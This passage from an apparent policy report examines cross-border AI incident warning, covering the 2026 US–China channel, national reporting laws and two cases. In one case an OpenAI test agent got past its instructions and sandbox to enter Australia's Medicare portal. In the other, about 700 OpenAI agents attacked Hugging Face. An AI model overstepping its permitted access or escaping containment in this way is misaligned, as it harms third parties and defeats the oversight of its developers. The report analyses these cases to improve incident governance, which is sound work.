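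Scales for AI events also exist, but they have their own problems. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* uses a language model to read incident reports and rate each incident on five levels for each of 13 kinds of harm. It assesses each incident separately, so it misses harm that builds up over many events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, also uses five levels, the highest for events that cause more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Thresholds like these work for deaths and money, but there is no agreed unit for lost privacy or damaged trust.

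One case in the trial by Gomez and colleagues involved the chatbot Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual images an hour. By the scale's numerical descriptions, the case reached level 3 for several kinds of harm but level 4 for none, and the scale had no way to combine them. The case still met their criteria for escalation once they grouped the images together and judged the harm as a whole, so the result evidently depended more on the assessors' judgement than on the scale.

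Even a good severity scale would be a poor way to decide when a country must warn others, because severity often becomes clear too late. Japan first rated Fukushima at level 4, then at level 5, and raised the rating to level 7 only a month after the accident. If the duty to warn had depended on the correct rating, the warning would have come a month late. Governments should first report that a defined event has occurred, and rate it when they know more.

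INES can rate an event that released no radiation by how many layers of protection failed, an approach that would suit AI particularly well. An AI scale could count the safeguards an agent got past, such as its instructions, the limits of its test environment and the defences of the target system. The Medicare intrusion would then rank well above an attempt the portal had blocked, even though the files the agent opened were mostly harmless.

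## The US–China channel for AI incidents and the cross-border incidents of 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. It is the clearest case so far of closed sharing for crises, because it has only two members and each decides what to send. That same month, American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models.

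### From a proposal to two texts

The two governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, following a 2023 meeting between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that the Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI by China and others, and the Chinese objected to American "restrictions and pressure". The talks did not produce an alert system.

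On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Bessent did not explain how it would work. When a journalist asked China's foreign ministry on 24 September whether China had agreed, the spokesman referred the question to the department in charge, according to TMTPost's *中方是否已同意建立中美人工智能安全对话机制？*.

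Both governments announced an agreement at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. The White House published its fact sheet late on 25 September, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passage on AI. Xinhua, China's state news agency, published the Chinese version the next day in *Urgent* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
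| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | A dialogue on AI |
| Subject of the talks | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |

President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term, but the Chinese text kept "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording and that the parties could discuss the matter further, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制*.

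The two texts probably cover the same systems, because the Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. Researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than people, and under that definition the American text would exclude most of the incidents that governments have faced so far.

A more important uncertainty is how serious an incident must be to justify using the channel. Bessent's proposal of 20 September was limited to threats to national security, but neither text includes that limit. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. Of the five parts of a duty to warn, the texts settle only who receives the warning. They also do not create a duty, because agreeing to set up a channel does not oblige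 either government to use it.

On 28 September China's Commerce Ministry added that the dialogue was part of the two countries' trade consultations, with He and Bessent in charge, and that they had already held a first session (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). The arrangement gives the AI talks the attention of senior officials who meet often. But it also exposes the talks to trade disputes, and neither man's office specialises in computer security.

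### What November added

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a direct line on which the US and Chinese governments could warn each other of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he warned they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

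Exchanging testing practices is routine work, so the dialogue could provide some of the regular contact the crisis channel needs. But Bessent was describing what he expected, and the September texts mention only an exchange of views.

A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

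Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump named superintelligence as an area for cooperation. The two sides agreed to write an action plan for their relationship as a whole, but the account does not mention the incident channel.

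The American side described more agreement on AI than the Chinese account did, but not more on the channel. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on the technology. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (2026). On 20 November Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account records only Xi's more general remark about human control.

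The leaders' meeting was also separate from the dialogue session that both governments had promised for November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the governments had confirmed the session for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade consultations. None of these accounts of the Shenzhen meeting specifies a trigger, a contact point or a deadline for the channel.

The preparations continued despite a new trade dispute. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China threatened countermeasures. A harder test may come in January, when the two countries' trade truce is due to expire, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

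### Whether the two governments would use it

Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that the channel could become the first US–China mechanism designed for AI crises. In his view, the two countries need only recognise that they share vulnerabilities, and do not have to trust each other first. Named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures would help them establish the facts and each other's intentions early in a crisis.

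Suppose an AI agent disables the computers at a port in Shanghai, and the traffic comes from American servers. Chinese officials might suspect an attack by the US government. A call from Washington saying that a company had lost control of the agent during a test and was shutting it down could stop them from retaliating. The call would be useful even if the Americans explained nothing about how the agent worked.

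Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe the caller, since a government might pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. Records that Chinese investigators could check against their own would make the caller's claim more credible. The September texts do not mention such evidence.

Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thought a notification mechanism was easily achievable, but he doubted the governments would use it effectively and expected it to do little to reduce competition. George Chen, a partner at the American advisory firm The Asia Group, considered the September talks a success because both sides had promised to continue them. He thought they could discuss more sensitive subjects once they trusted each other more.

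The record of earlier US–China hotlines supports Harjani's doubt. In 1999 American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the United States called an accident, and American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. A working line would not have helped, because the Chinese side did not want to talk.

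Using a channel regularly can make silence less likely. The United States and the Soviet Union opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in 1988. Their staff exchanged routine notices, such as those of planned missile launches, so they knew that the equipment worked and what a normal message looked like.

The Chinese and American militaries have a similar routine. Global Times (2026) reports that their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. That month, officials meeting in Shanghai reviewed how well the two sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air. The AI channel has no published rules for officials to review. The two governments could start with little effort by sending a weekly test message and holding a yearly exercise in which each side handles an invented incident.

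Trump's remarks after the September summit are another reason to expect little from the channel. He said he did not want to integrate American AI work with China's, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, because "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." This is close to the race argument for secrecy, which applies much less to short warnings than to capabilities. But staff might send nothing if they took his remark as a general instruction.

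### What companies have to tell governments

A government can share through the channel only what it knows, and the law determines how much developers must tell it. The table compares the main reporting duties as of November 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for an initial report under the code of practice |
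| California | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced kind | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |
| China | Network operators, including those that run AI services | Cyber incidents above a set severity | Generally 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
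| US federal law | No general duty on AI developers | – | – |

The European duty comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The code of practice is voluntary, but it sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Developers that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The deadlines run from when developers learn that their model was involved, so they cannot wait until they have finished investigating. They report to the AI Office in Brussels.

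California's SB 53 has required developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services since January 2026. This is probably the most important American reporting duty, because many leading American developers, including OpenAI, have their headquarters in California. But the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without such harm, but only if its behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act sets a much shorter reporting deadline but otherwise follows California's approach.

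China has the shortest reporting deadlines, under rules that took effect in November 2025. The rules cover cyber incidents in general and mainly concern harm to an operator's own network. A Chinese hospital whose booking system failed after an AI attack might have to report it within hours. It is much less clear whether a Chinese developer would have to report that its agent had entered a foreign computer.

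US federal law places no equivalent duty on AI developers. A 2022 law on critical infrastructure provides for reports of major cyber incidents within 72 hours, under rules that the federal cyber security agency has to write. That duty falls on the organisation that suffers the incident, which may not know that an AI agent was responsible.

The Chinese government may therefore hear of an attack on a Chinese network within hours, while the US government depends on what a developer volunteers or a state passes on. SB 53 allows California to share reports with the federal government but does not require it to. A company's report could go to an emergency office in Sacramento, then to Washington and finally to Beijing, but officials could stop it at either of the last two steps.

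None of the laws in the table requires the authority that receives a report to alert every foreign country at risk. These laws can support an international duty to warn, but they do not create one.

### The Medicare intrusion

The dates show why Australia learned so late that an OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare portal.

| Date | Days since the intrusion | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | 0 | No one; OpenAI and the Australian government both missed it |
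| 11 August | 54 | OpenAI |
| 10 September | 84 | Services Australia, through a public mailbox |
| 15 September | 89 | The Australian Signals Directorate |
| About 19 September | 93 | The prime minister |

It is unclear whether OpenAI told any American agency before it told Australia. If it did not, the US government had nothing to pass on. The United States and Australia are close intelligence partners, and both belong to the international network of AI institutes, so American officials would not have needed a new channel to reach the Australian government.

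#### With a two-state channel

If the US–China channel had existed in June, Australia would still have learned of the intrusion on 10 September. Australia would not have been a member, and the September texts do not give countries outside the channel a right to be told. The intrusion, which exposed aggregate statistics and file names, would also have fallen well short of the national-security threshold that Bessent first proposed.

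If American officials had known of the intrusion in August and chosen to report it to China, China might have benefited, because its agencies could have searched the logs of their own data portals. China would then have known more about the intrusion than the country whose files the agent had opened, even though the agent might never have accessed Chinese systems.

A US–China channel could help Australia indirectly. To send useful alerts to Beijing, the US government would need an office that collected incident reports from companies at any hour, and that office could also alert Canberra. But the United States could set up such an office without China.

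#### With a collective duty to notify

The result depends heavily on which incidents states must report. If they had to report only incidents that caused serious harm, the Medicare intrusion would probably not have qualified. A treaty could instead cover any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into a computer system in another country, giving companies 72 hours to tell their government and the government another 24 to tell all members.

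OpenAI would have had to report by 14 August, and Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. Other members could have started checking their own portals the same day. A reporting duty that applied only to states might have saved no time, because the United States could not have reported what OpenAI had not told it.

The existing company laws would not reliably have filled that gap. The intrusion caused no death or injury, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it met California's test for deception. The European code's five-day limit would have expired on 16 August, but lawyers could dispute whether the breach was serious enough and whether an internal test affecting Australia fell under European law. Even a report to European authorities would not have guaranteed that the Australian government was told.

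The 54 days before OpenAI noticed the intrusion made up almost two-thirds of the total delay, and no deadline that started on 11 August could have shortened them.

#### With routine reporting

A routine system could have shortened those 54 days by making companies check for incidents regularly. For example, developers could have been required to review the records of all agent tests with internet access at the end of each month, and to report any unauthorised entry within a week. A review on 30 June could then have found the intrusion, and Australia would have heard about it by 7 July, 65 days sooner than it did.

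This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the review would have found what OpenAI missed. An agent can visit thousands of pages during a test, and its developer may not recognise that one of them was off limits. Standards for keeping and searching records would make such a visit more likely to be found, and outside evaluators could check a sample. With a standing list of contacts, the warning would also not have gone to a public mailbox.

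| Arrangement | When Australia would have heard | Days saved | What had to go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state channel | 10 September | 0 | Nothing; Australia is outside it |
| Collective duty on states and companies | 15 August | 26 | The trigger covers entry without serious harm |
| Monthly reviews and reports | 7 July | 65 | The first review finds the intrusion |

The deadlines are invented, so the exact time saved matters less than the reason for the order. Noticing the intrusion took the longest, and that is a task for routine work. If OpenAI had noticed it on 19 June, a duty to warn within days would have been faster than a monthly report.

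### The Hugging Face attack

The July attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face, which involved about 700 OpenAI agents, unfolded much faster. OpenAI's technical report and coverage by Fortune, both from August, date it to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

In this case the victim knew of the attack before the developer knew it was the source. For four days the attack was public but its origin was unclear, and another government could have been a suspect. Chinese developers also publish models on Hugging Face, so China had a direct interest in what happened there.

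The US–China channel would have been more useful here than in the Medicare case. From 16 July the two governments could have asked each other what they knew and asked for time before anyone drew conclusions. At first American officials could only have said that they did not know where the agents came from. After 20 July, if OpenAI had informed them, they could have explained that the agents came from a private company's test.

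A collective duty would have added little to the first public warning, which Hugging Face had already issued. But it could have given other governments more detail about which systems to check, and under the same hypothetical deadlines as before, they would have heard by 24 July that OpenAI's agents were the likely source. Many countries have companies that use models from Hugging Face, so a message to Beijing alone would have left out most of the exposed users.

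Monthly reports would have been useless during an attack that lasted three days. Routine checks beforehand on whether the test environment could contain the agents might have helped. Rules for such checks could have prevented the incident, while an alert could only have limited the damage.

### Two members and everyone else

Other countries receive information from the channel only if the United States or China chooses to pass it on. Both incidents show why this matters, since an American company's agents can cause harm in a country that has no leading AI developer, and that country may need a warning most urgently. The channel could even make a wider arrangement less likely, because the governments with the most information would already have a way to protect themselves.

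China's foreign ministry says that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI, but that China is also willing to talk to the United States directly. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*, a spokesman said this on 28 September after a journalist suggested that the new US–China channel was closer to the American preference for narrow talks on safety than to China's usual multilateral approach.

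The channel's main merit is that the United States and China both accepted it despite their rivalry. China is outside the network of AI institutes, and the UN's Dialogue does not handle emergencies. Other countries would also benefit if a call stopped either of them from mistaking an accident for an attack, since a US–China conflict would harm many more people than a typical AI incident. These benefits remain mostly potential while the two governments have published no contacts or procedures.

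A Cold War agreement shows both the merit and the limit of a channel between two rivals. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. They did this 15 years before states agreed on a collective duty to report civilian nuclear accidents. The agreement was in force when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, but it did not require the Soviet Union to warn Sweden, because it had only two parties and did not cover power stations.

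The United States and China could reduce the same weakness in their AI channel without admitting new members. They could agree that whoever receives an alert may forward a short version, without the model's name or the method, to any country at risk. In the Medicare case, China could then have told Australia to check its data portals, if the United States had known enough to send the alert and had not already called Australia itself. But the sender would lose some control over its information and might send fewer alerts as a result. Each government could avoid that problem by promising to warn affected countries directly, but this would depend on the same company reports that were missing in August.
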